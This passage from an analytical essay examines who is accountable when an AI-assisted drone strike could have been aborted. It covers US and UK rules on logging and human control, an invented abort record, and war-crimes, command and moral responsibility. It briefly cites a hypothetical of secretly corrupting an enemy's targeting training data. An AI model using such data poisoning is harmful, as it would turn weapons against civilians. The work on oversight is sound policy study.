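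Two exemptions could leave gaps in the truck's record. The clause does not cover laser-guided munitions, so it would apply to the drone but perhaps not to the missile's path after launch. It also does not cover a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify possible targets. If the Pentagon treated the targeting software as separate from the drone, the software might not have to store the score that led the commander to approve the strike.

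The same bill would create a central repository of operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour, run by the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill includes a similar repository, which would also cover near misses and require records of target selection data and logic. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, which would leave the office poorly equipped to run a new repository.

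"Near miss" is the most useful addition for aborts, but its meaning is uncertain. An operator who stops a strike because the software mistook a farm truck for a rocket carrier has caught a failure, and the repository should record it. If the operator stops the strike because two people walk into the courtyard, the software may have worked perfectly. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco) describes the repository as a way to track when AI systems "break down". On that narrow reading, the courtyard abort would not count. Congress could settle this by including any attack that somebody stopped after approval, whatever the reason.

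According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the House version proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The House Armed Services Committee lists the programme under cybersecurity, which suggests that it mainly covers faulty or insecure software. It would be a poor substitute for a record of what operators do.

None of this was law by late November 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that staff were still negotiating a compromise. The Senate text, *Senate Bill 4784*, also covers oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement and reporting on the Pentagon's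 progress with the civilian harm instruction. If the bills expire, the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.

### Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, is mainly about managing projects. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks and document their decisions throughout a system's life. A British investigator could therefore expect to find out who accepted the risk that targeting software would overlook people, and why.

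JSP 936 does not set out a standard record for an aborted strike. Anyone reviewing the incident could use the policy to help explain why the software was in service, but would need the crew's video and radio recordings to establish what happened in the courtyard. The Schiff bill would go further on individual attacks by requiring a record of what the operator did. However, the British rules already apply, while the bill may never become law.

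### A sample record for the truck

The invented record below follows the earlier assumptions about the truck. In it, the commander approved an abort point in advance, the pilot called the abort, and the sensor operator moved the laser.

| Time | Entry | Dispute it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58:10 | Software proposes the truck as a rocket carrier, score 0.92, no people detected | Whether a person or the software first picked the truck |
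| 14:00:30 | Commander approves the strike, and the field to the east as an abort point if civilians appear | Whether the crew could divert the missile |
| 14:02:00.0 | Pilot releases the missile; the screen shows an empty courtyard | Whether the crew fired despite seeing people |
| 14:02:05.0 | Camera records two people entering | Whether they arrived before or after release |
| 14:02:06.5 | The two people appear on the screen; the software gives no alert | How long the crew had to react, and whether the software helped |
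| 14:02:09.5 | Pilot calls "abort": "two people, possibly children" | Who stopped the strike, and on what ground |
| 14:02:12.0 | Laser starts to move towards the field | Whether the crew carried out the abort promptly |
| 14:02:25.0 | Missile hits the field; crew see no casualties | Whether the abort worked |
| 14:09:00 | Commander decides against a second attack for now | Whether a superior overruled the abort |

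The crew would not have to write anything while the missile was in flight, because machines can record the times and the intercom captures the reason in the pilot's own words. That account is more reliable than one the pilot writes the next day, after learning who the two people were.

The entry for the screen has to preserve what the crew saw, including any labels the software added. If the software had filtered out the two people, the raw heat image would show them clearly, and an investigator who saw only that image might blame the pilot for ignoring them. Keeping both the raw image and the one on the screen would show that the display was at fault.

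The two clocks also have to be synchronized, because the drone timestamps the video and a ground station timestamps the pilot's words. If the ground clock were two seconds fast, the record would put the abort call at 14:02:11.5, and the pilot would seem to have hesitated for five seconds after the people appeared rather than three.

Some disputes would remain, because the record cannot establish whether two deaths would have been excessive, and "no casualties seen" does not prove that nobody was lying in the grass. But the record would protect the crew from an accusation that they had waited too long, and it would give the software's developers a reason to find out why there was no alert.

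A copy of the abort record should go promptly to an office outside the unit, which would make entries harder to change later. The Schiff bill would require officials to check that a new AI weapon has secure logging before the military uses it, unless the weapon is in an exempt category.

### Training and tests

Enforcement starts before any strike, with training. American air controllers must earn a certificate and keep practising to retain it, and an instructor can fail one who misses a reason to abort. For AI weapons, the Schiff bill would require a review of training and procedures every three months and regular reports to Congress on operators' training. A useful exercise would sometimes put people into the courtyard after release, without warning the crew, and record whether the crew noticed them and how long it took.

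The stop function needs its own tests, with many trials. If an abort command works in 20 trials out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure. Engineers can run many of these trials in simulators, but some have to use real radio links and jamming.

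The bills are weaker here than on records. The Schiff bill allows testers to examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, but doesn't require it. The committee largely based its text on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would make each approval valid for three years and extend it to substantially similar versions of a weapon. A software update that slowed the abort command by two seconds might count as substantially similar, even though the delay could make an abort too late to save the people in the courtyard.

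The Schiff bill would require the Secretary to review weapons already in use and immediately stop using any he could not certify. But elsewhere the bill calls for a justification for keeping non-compliant weapons in service, so the department might argue that Congress expected some to stay in use.

### When somebody ignores the call

American military law has no separate offence of ignoring an abort call, so prosecutors would have to use the general offences of disobedience or dereliction of duty. The best-known case involved a crewed aircraft. In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire near Kandahar and asked permission to shoot back. A controller told him to hold fire. Schmidt announced that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb, killing four Canadian soldiers who were training.

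The Air Force first charged Schmidt with manslaughter but eventually dealt with the case without a trial. In 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. The recordings made it hard to dispute that the controller had said "hold fire", but they could not establish whether Schmidt reasonably believed he was under attack. He argued that nobody had told him about the exercise. The Canadians would have reported the attack even if the bomb had missed. If a drone crew ignores an abort call and the missile hurts nobody, there may be no complaint, and commanders would then learn that the call was ignored only by checking the recordings.

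### Protection for people who call an abort

Federal law protects American service members from reprisals when they report to their commanders, an inspector general or Congress what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. A pilot who aborts a strike because two people have appeared has not necessarily reported a violation, so the law may not apply if the pilot later loses a promotion. A safer rule would expressly bar reprisals for any abort made in good faith before weapon release, while allowing punishment for a crew member who never looked at the screen.

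The Schiff bill would let people who operate military AI report concerns to oversight officials, confidentially in many cases. Confidentiality would not cover "significant misconduct", an unclear exception that could discourage operators from admitting mistakes that contributed to a near miss. The protection also depends on the officials who receive the reports, because operators have less reason to risk their careers by going to an inspector general whose independence they doubt. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former national security personnel who describe the Trump administration's firing of inspectors general as part of a wider move towards less accountability.

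### Would detailed logs do harm?

Operators might become defensive if they expected lawyers to replay every word. A sensor operator who says "possibly children" creates evidence against the whole crew if the strike continues, so some operators may say nothing. Others might abort justified strikes because an abort seems easier to defend than a death. Silence is the more serious danger, because the crew needs to hear doubts while it can still divert the missile.

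American drone crews are already recorded, so a standard abort record would add little surveillance, and it would preserve evidence in their favour when they stopped a strike for a good reason. The military could also keep lessons from near misses separate from discipline, as it already does with aircraft accidents. After an accident, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those witnesses' confidential statements to discipline them. A second inquiry gathers its own evidence for other purposes. A near-miss archive could work the same way. It should not shield anyone who deliberately ignored an abort call, and it need not, because a disciplinary inquiry could still use the original recordings.

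The risk that an enemy will exploit abort records depends on how much detail the military publishes. Detailed records, like published ROE, could show fighters how to force an abort, although they may learn some of this anyway by watching missiles land in empty fields. That risk is a good reason to withhold the sample record above, which includes times and the approved abort point, but not to withhold an annual total. After a year's delay, the Pentagon could publish the number of strikes approved, the numbers stopped before and after weapon release, and a few broad reasons for stopping them, without naming places. Congress could review the full records in secret to check the totals.

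## Who is legally answerable when nobody stops the strike?

An operator who lets an unlawful strike continue may commit a war crime, but prosecutors would usually have to prove that the operator knew what the missile was about to do. Carelessness is more likely to lead to a lesser military charge, a reprimand or no punishment. A commander can be guilty of approving the strike or of failing to prevent a subordinate's crime, and the two accusations require different proof. The state can be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime.

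### Whether doing nothing can be a war crime

Treaties mostly define war crimes as acts, such as directing an attack against civilians or launching one that causes excessive harm. An operator who watches a missile hit two people without aborting the strike has instead failed to act. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes it a crime in itself to break the duty to cancel an attack, as Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

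An operator who saw the two people in the courtyard before release and fired has launched an attack. If they walked in after release, a prosecutor would have to show that letting the missile hit them was legally equivalent to attacking them. Most national legal systems accept this idea, called *commission by omission*, when the accused had a legal duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches, the Protocol's most serious violations, that "result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The Rome Statute has no such general clause. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means.

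Even where the law recognises liability for omissions, the operator must have had a duty to act and the ability to do so. Lawyers broadly agree that the duty to suspend an attack binds the people carrying it out, though a defence lawyer could argue that someone who only monitors an autonomous weapon is not carrying out its attack. Ability depends on the facts. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2020) quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who give less weight to formal authority than to having "the practical possibility to take precautions" and knowing the risks. An operator whose link to the drone is jammed cannot take precautions through it. An analyst who recognises a child but can only type a message can give a warning but cannot stop the missile.

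Omission liability also fits the Protocol better than the Rome Statute because it usually applies to crimes defined by a result. The Protocol's grave breaches require death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing or launching the attack. Bo reports Knut Dörmann's narrower view that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if the failure shows an intent to attack civilians unlawfully.

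In the truck example, a prosecutor might avoid this dispute by arguing that the operator actively directed the attack, since he had to keep the laser on the truck until impact. A court could accept that theory, but it is untested and wouldn't work against someone watching a fire-and-forget missile or an autonomous munition. If courts did accept it, they could convict a laser operator more easily than someone whose weapon is harder to stop.

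### What the operator must have known

Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the accused intentionally directed the attack at them. Article 30 says a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Spadaro (2023), *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges read that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

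An operator who foresees a risk and accepts it therefore does not meet the standard for liability. Suppose the operator thinks there is a one in three chance that the two people will still be beside the truck at impact, and keeps the laser where it is. The operator is taking a terrible risk but is not virtually certain that they will die. Lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, which is close to what English-speaking courts call recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court in the Katanga case declined to extend liability to it. Bo notes that opinions still differ on whether the statute excludes it completely.

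Nobody in the truck example aims at the two people, so the more natural charge is launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. This is harder to prove against an operator than against a commander, because an operator who doesn't know what the truck is carrying can hardly know that two deaths are excessive. The timing also makes the case harder to prosecute, because the courtyard was empty at launch and the operator learned of the expected harm only afterwards.

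Additional Protocol I is stricter on some attacks. Its grave breaches must be "wilful", which the Red Cross commentary interprets as including recklessness. If the operator suspected that the truck belonged to a farmer and let the missile hit it anyway, killing him, that might be a grave breach. But for attacks that cause excessive harm to bystanders, the Protocol also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, so recklessness is unlikely to be enough in the case of the two people in the courtyard.

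Bo imagines an autonomous weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but hits a bus full of civilians, while an operator who could have stopped it does nothing. She thinks such errors are most likely to break the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which do not distinguish between military and civilian targets. But neither treaty has a specific war crime for every breach of that ban. International courts have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Indiscriminate attacks do not fit that crime easily, because they involve a failure to aim properly rather than an intention to hit civilians.

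Lowering the standard to *dolus eventualis* would not solve this. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, summarising another article by Bo, reports that even this standard might not be met in most cases where people and machines share the work. An operator has to recognise a risk before accepting it, and can't do so when software filters people out of what the operator sees.

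The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller considers worries about an accountability gap overstated. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes his argument as a comparison between the mistakes of autonomous weapons and those of people. The comparison is partly fair, because even without AI, an operator who carelessly fails to notice two people on a video screen escapes a war crimes conviction. But software could make such cases more common by giving one person more attacks to supervise and less time to understand each.

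### Dereliction of duty

If any court tried an American operator, it would most likely be an American court-martial. To prove dereliction of duty, prosecutors must show that the operator had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. They don't have to prove that the operator wanted anyone to die or knew that the deaths would be excessive. If the failure results in a death, the maximum sentence is 18 months' confinement for neglect and two years for wilful dereliction.

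The offence does not cover honest incompetence. Unlike an operator who was reading a phone, one who watched the screen carefully but could not make out two blurred figures has a defence. The duty must also be specific enough for a court to judge whether the operator performed it, so an instruction to "watch the courtyard until impact" is much easier to enforce than one to "exercise appropriate judgment".

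Prosecutors could also consider involuntary manslaughter, which requires culpable negligence and carries up to ten years in prison. They would have to prove that the killing was unlawful, and the defence would argue that the deaths were an accidental result of a lawful attack on a military target.

Commanders seldom go this far. Six officers received reprimands or milder letters after the Uruzgan attack, but none faced a court-martial. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished for the Kabul strike. The Air Force's inspector general had found mistakes, but no violation of the law.

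### The commander's own decision

A commander's direct liability for approving a strike depends on what they knew and intended at that moment. If the courtyard looked empty and there was good intelligence that the truck held rockets, the approval was not a crime, even though two people later died.

The legal position changes if the operator reports the two people in time to stop the strike. A commander who answers "continue" has given an order with full knowledge of the facts, so a prosecutor doesn't need to base the case on a failure to act. A commander who hears the report and says nothing is in a weaker position than an operator who stayed silent, because the commander is more likely to know whether destroying the truck justified killing two people.

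The law is less clear about how much checking a commander must do before approving a target proposed by software. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes an officer with ninety seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has given a confidence score of 0.94. The officer also has to work out whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The legal test is still what a reasonable commander would have done, but according to the article, published Australian doctrine does not explain how to apply that test to a machine's recommendation. The article proposes that commanders repeat the score, the model's name and the source of its data aloud before approving a strike, and that a second officer approve the riskier ones. This routine would also give a court a definite standard for judging whether an approval was careless.

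### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is a separate accusation, concerning crimes committed by subordinates. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Under Additional Protocol I, the knowledge requirement is met if the commander had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is met if a military commander "should have known", which comes close to punishing negligence.

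That low threshold helps prosecutors only if a subordinate committed a crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate's crime must be complete, including its mental element. On this view, a careless commander can be guilty if the operator deliberately let civilians die. If the operator was careless too, the commander is not guilty, and the strike may be unlawful without either of them having committed a war crime.

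The time available limits a commander's duty to prevent a crime. Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal case law, cites a 2005 judgment that the duty depends on the superior's "material ability to intervene". A commander who isn't watching the video cannot prevent a crime that lasts 20 seconds, but the duty to punish begins once the commander learns of it. If the operator let the missile continue on purpose and the commander deletes the recording, the commander may become criminally responsible for a strike they would have stopped. If the commander knew beforehand that the operator intended to kill civilians, punishing the crime later does not make up for failing to prevent it.

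The American military code has no separate offence of command responsibility. In 1971, a court-martial acquitted Captain Ernest Medina, Lieutenant Calley's company commander at My Lai, after the judge told its members that they could convict him only if he had actually known of the killings. Actual knowledge is harder to prove than that a commander "should have known", the standard at the International Criminal Court, so an American commander may be less likely to be convicted at home than there.

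### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Some lawyers would close the gap by treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) are the main advocates, in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. As Spadaro presents their argument, a commander can withdraw or replace a weapon, or restrict it to an area and a period of time, much as with a soldier. They also argue that a commander can be liable even if the weapon has no guilty mind. Some scholars hold that a commander can be liable for a crime by a soldier whom a court would excuse, for example because of a mental disorder, and Buchan and Tsagourias apply the same reasoning to a machine that attacks civilians.

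Spadaro rejects both steps. Commanders also withdraw and restrict ordinary weapons, but that doesn't make the weapons subordinates. International judges identify effective control partly by the power to promote and discipline people, and a commander can't discipline a drone or send it to a prosecutor. A soldier with an excuse is an exception because people can normally form intent, which no machine can do. Her argument is more convincing because the doctrine exists to make commanders train, supervise and punish people who can understand an order.

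Applying command responsibility to machines would also make a commander guilty of a war crime because a sensor failed. Bo suggests that the duties criminal law already imposes on people who control dangerous things fit better. A court can treat the weapon as such a thing and ask whether the person supervising it failed to stop it.

Spadaro writes that a machine's first malfunction may not lead to anyone's conviction, but it puts both the operator and the commander on notice. If the targeting software has already hidden people near one truck, a commander who allows its use near another knows of the danger. To avoid responsibility, the commander may have to stop using the software until someone corrects it.

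### Developers

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineers who wrote the targeting software may have finished their work before the war began. Spadaro adds that prosecutors would have to prove a causal link between the programming and the crime. Several people made decisions in between, including the officials who tested the software, the commander who approved the truck and the operator who released the missile.

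Intent is the bigger obstacle. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* argues that programmers, designers and manufacturers can be directly responsible only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to the crime. An engineer who set a filter too high and so removed people from the picture has made an error, perhaps a negligent one. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* gives an example where intent would be much clearer. A state's cyber specialist who wants civilians to die secretly corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's targeting system mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets.

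Victims also have great difficulty suing the manufacturer in an American court. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law protects the government and its contractors from liability for combat activities. The Pentagon can still enforce its contract, and a company that lied about its tests could face a fraud case, but neither remedy gives the victims' families a right to compensation.

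### The state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. Everything members of its armed forces do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. Victims and other states don't have to identify a guilty individual, and they have to prove intent only if the broken rule requires it.

State responsibility matters when a failure is spread among several people. Suppose an analyst's warning arrives late, the software gives no alert and a tired operator hesitates for six seconds. A court might find no individual guilty of a crime, but these failures together may show that the state did not do everything feasible to protect the two people. Spadaro notes that failing to take precautions is not an international crime but can make the state responsible.

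A strike by an autonomous weapon can still be attributed to the state that uses it. Gaeta argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the attack is always legally the act of the weapon's user, even when the weapon hits something the user didn't intend. Pacholska observes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that much of the debate about such weapons concerns a supposed "responsibility gap". The gap is much narrower for states than for individuals.

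A state is legally responsible only if it breached international law, and a civilian death doesn't by itself prove a breach. Enforcement is also weak, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility. By then, no court had convicted any member of the ship's crew.

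### The truck in four versions

Suppose the truck was taking old rockets to a depot, both people were civilians, the missile killed them, and their deaths were clearly excessive. The commander had approved the field as an abort point, and the operator controlled the laser. The table shows the likely results and splits the version in which somebody calls an abort into two cases.

| What happened | Operator | Commander | Developer | State |
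|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the people and did nothing | Wilful dereliction; war crime possible but unsettled | Not guilty if unaware, but must report it | Not liable | Responsible |
| Did not look | Dereliction through neglect; war crime unlikely | Possible dereliction for poor supervision | Not liable | Probably responsible |
| Saw them too late | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless people were expected there | Not liable, unless the company hid a known delay | Depends on the planning |
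| Called an abort, but the system ignored it | Not guilty | Possible dereliction if the fault was known | Possible fraud if the company hid the fault | Unsettled |
| Called an abort, but a superior ignored it | Depends on what the operator did next | War crime, if they understood the report | Not liable | Responsible |

An operator who saw the people 6.5 seconds after release had time to save them, and a war crimes prosecutor could prove without much trouble that the operator had the duty and the ability to do so. The court would still have to decide whether keeping the laser still was an act or an omission, whether the Rome Statute covers omissions, and whether the operator knew enough about the rockets to understand that two deaths would be excessive. A court-martial could convict the operator of wilful dereliction without answering any of these questions.

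If the operator didn't look, they didn't know, and the war crimes charge probably fails. It might succeed if the operator looked away on purpose because they expected to see children. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is unsettled whether the international court would do so here. Investigators should also ask why the operator wasn't looking. If the commander had assigned the operator twenty targets in five minutes, the commander may be partly responsible for the neglect.

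When the two people enter the courtyard 15 seconds after release, the operator cannot divert the missile in time, so nobody is guilty of failing to divert it. The legal question is then about the decision to approve the strike. If families crossed the courtyard at that hour every afternoon, the commander should have chosen another time, place or weapon, and the state may be responsible for that failure. If people had never gone there before, the two deaths may be an accident for which nobody is legally answerable.

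Suppose instead that the operator moved the laser in time and the missile still flew on to the truck. The operator did everything the law required. The commander could be liable only if earlier tests or strikes had revealed the fault. The law is unsettled on whether the state is responsible for a failure that careful testing could not have found. In Gaeta's view, the strike is still the state's act, but the duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible.

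Prosecutors have their strongest case when a superior ignores the call to abort. The superior knew about the two people, knew the truck's military value and had the authority to stop the strike. If the order to continue was clearly criminal, the operator had a duty to refuse it and could also be guilty if they put the laser back on the truck. A superior who misheard "children" as "soldiers" would have a defence of mistake, so the outcome may depend on the intercom recording.

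### Whether a designated commander would be liable

Senator Schiff's bill, in the text published by the U.S. Senate, would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each attack or type of attack involving an AI weapon the bill covers. The commander would answer under existing military and international law, however much AI contributed to choosing or attacking the target. The commander would also have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

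The bill contains no new offence or penalty, and the existing laws it relies on still require proof of knowledge or neglect. Designating a commander on the form would not bind an international court either. So the designated commander could not be convicted of a war crime just because the operator looked away.

The definition of the designated commander makes a conviction even less likely. The commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. That could be a general in another country who knows nothing about the truck, while the colonel who approved the strike has no designation. Because one designation can cover a whole type of attack, the general might be accountable for hundreds of strikes with no realistic chance of stopping any of them.

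The rule could still create some liability indirectly, because dereliction requires a duty and a statute can impose one. If the general let crews use a weapon in villages without asking how late they could abort, prosecutors could argue that the general had failed to exercise the control Congress required. The offense would be poor supervision, not killing the two people. Because of the designation, investigators would also know whom to question first, and everyone in the chain would find it harder to say that the decision belonged to someone else.

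Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the weapon's situation, supervising it, and intervening in or ending its use of force. Responsibility in this sense is an ability, and the definition does not provide for punishing someone who fails to use it. The definition also requires the ability to intervene only "when appropriate given system design", so a company could design a munition that nobody can recall and argue that intervention was never appropriate for it.

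Even so, Kelly's bill might help future prosecutions more than Schiff's. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) argues that, at least in some situations, a person must have been able to supervise and stop a weapon to be convicted of failing to stop it, and calls for a treaty to guarantee that ability. Schiff's rule would identify a person with a duty, and Kelly's would help ensure that someone could perform it. Neither would reduce the knowledge required to convict someone of a war crime.

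Kelly's bill could, however, make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance. It would require a report whenever an AI weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked that target, and would require the lessons to be shared throughout the department. A commander who had received a report that the software overlooked people near parked trucks, for example, could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger.

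## Is it fair to hold the person who could have stopped it responsible?

A court may acquit an operator whom the victims' relatives still blame, and the relatives may be right, because moral responsibility doesn't depend on what a prosecutor can prove. The case for blaming the operator in the truck example is short:

1. A person is responsible for a harm that they could knowingly have prevented.
2. The operator could knowingly have prevented the two deaths by aborting the strike.
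3. So the operator is responsible for the two deaths.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is too broad. If the truck were firing at a platoon, an operator could be right not to abort, even knowing that aborting would save the two people. The premise also covers everyone on the radio channel who saw the two people and kept quiet, since any of them could have called an abort. Several people can be responsible for the same death, but the one whose task was to watch the courtyard is more to blame than one who was busy with the fuel. Under a better version, people are responsible for a harm if they could knowingly have prevented it without sacrificing too much, and others could reasonably expect them to do so.

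The second premise depends on the facts. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts around their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible for the loss. An operator who first sees the two people when it is too late to divert the missile is in the technician's position, with a delay of seconds instead of minutes.

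An operator who was reading a phone didn't know about the two people, but is still to blame for choosing not to look. An operator whose software had filtered the people out made no such choice.

A heavy workload makes it harder to judge whether an operator could have stopped a strike. An operator with time to check only seven of 20 proposed trucks could have checked any one of them, but not all. Suppose the fourteenth truck belonged to a farmer, and the operator let the strike go ahead without checking it. An investigator who looks only at that truck will find a person with the authority and the means to stop the attack. But the operator could have checked it only by leaving another truck unchecked, and had no reason to prefer this one. The commander who set the pace didn't know about the farmer either, but could have predicted that some unchecked trucks would be wrong targets.

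Pressure from a commander is a weaker excuse, because an operator who fears a reprimand can still move the laser. Most people would blame that operator less than one under no pressure, but they would not excuse someone who knew that children were about to die. The commander who applied the pressure is also to blame, but that doesn't make the operator blameless.

According to Matthias, calling a person responsible can mean that they should be able to explain what they intended and believed, or that others may rightly resent or praise them. It is fair to ask every operator who could have stopped a strike for an explanation, but whether they deserve blame depends on that explanation.

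### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which no person is responsible. He called this a *responsibility gap*. Ordinarily, the user is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This division fails for a machine that keeps changing its behaviour in use, because the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the user can't control it. He also thought that a human supervisor could not close the gap if the machine had more information than the supervisor or worked too fast to follow. His argument about supervision applies even to targeting software that stays fixed during an operation, though his argument about learning does not.

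The philosopher Robert Sparrow used this gap to argue against using such weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who built a system meant to make its own choices, or the commander, who did not choose the victims. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. If nobody can, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and grieving relatives never learn who was responsible for the deaths or why they happened.

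Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. The laser-guided missile in the truck example is not such a weapon, because people chose the target and can steer the missile. A munition that searches for trucks by itself is closer to being one.

Giving someone the power to abort a strike seems to solve the problem, because that person can answer for it. Sparrow agrees that requiring an operator to approve lethal force would avoid his dilemma for a while. He expected this not to last, because the demand for speed that leads to autonomous weapons also pushes people out of the decision. It is also possible that the operator will remain but lose most of their real control.

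### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, applies the idea to the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering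 system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was in a mode that let one steering station take control from another. Control moved to a second station without the crew intending it, and they became confused while trying to get it back. ProPublica later reported that nobody who had developed or introduced the system had faced any known consequences.

The sailors had the authority and the controls to steer the ship, but the system made it hard for them to know which station was steering. An operator who approves one proposal every 15 seconds from a screen that hides people is in a similar position. After a bad strike, the log would show that the operator was in charge and didn't stop it.

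The crumple zone is a useful warning against stopping an investigation too early, but a poor general defence for operators. A badly designed screen does not excuse an operator who saw two children on it and let the missile hit them. Finding the designer at fault doesn't reduce the blame the operator deserves, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be shared out. Investigators could ask whether a competent person with the same training, screen and workload would probably have stopped the strike. If most would have failed to stop it, the armed force has put someone in place to take the blame and should look for the fault in its own planning.

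### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out two conditions for real control of a system, which includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and that others could hold them responsible for its effects.

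Tracking requires that the missile can respond to the arrival of two people in the courtyard. An abort command is one way to achieve this. A munition that breaks off whenever it detects people might also meet the condition, even with nobody watching. Even a perfect abort button would not be enough if the software hid the people from the operator. Tracing rules out using the operator as a crumple zone, because an operator who doesn't know that the software filters people out lacks the necessary understanding, though the official who approved the filter may have it.

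The theory explains why having a button does not amount to having control. It is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. The commander wants to destroy the rockets, while the law protects civilians. A missile that responds to one of these reasons may not respond to the other. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so an armed force could meet it by naming a well-informed general without protecting the people in the courtyard any better.

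DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful control and finds that all except the one from CNAS require the power to intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, requires "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". DiNapoli considers this requirement too narrow and contrary to what states do. In his own definition, control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes.

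State practice is a weak argument about morality, since states may all be doing something wrong. But the definition itself has some merit where little can change after launch, such as over empty sea.

### Can commanders and institutions close the gap?

Several philosophers answer Sparrow by looking for responsibility further up the chain of command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons. A commander who knows that a munition can't recognise people, and sends it into a village anyway, has risked other people's lives. Being unable to predict which people would die doesn't excuse the commander, just as someone who sets off fireworks in a crowd isn't excused by not knowing whom the sparks would hit.

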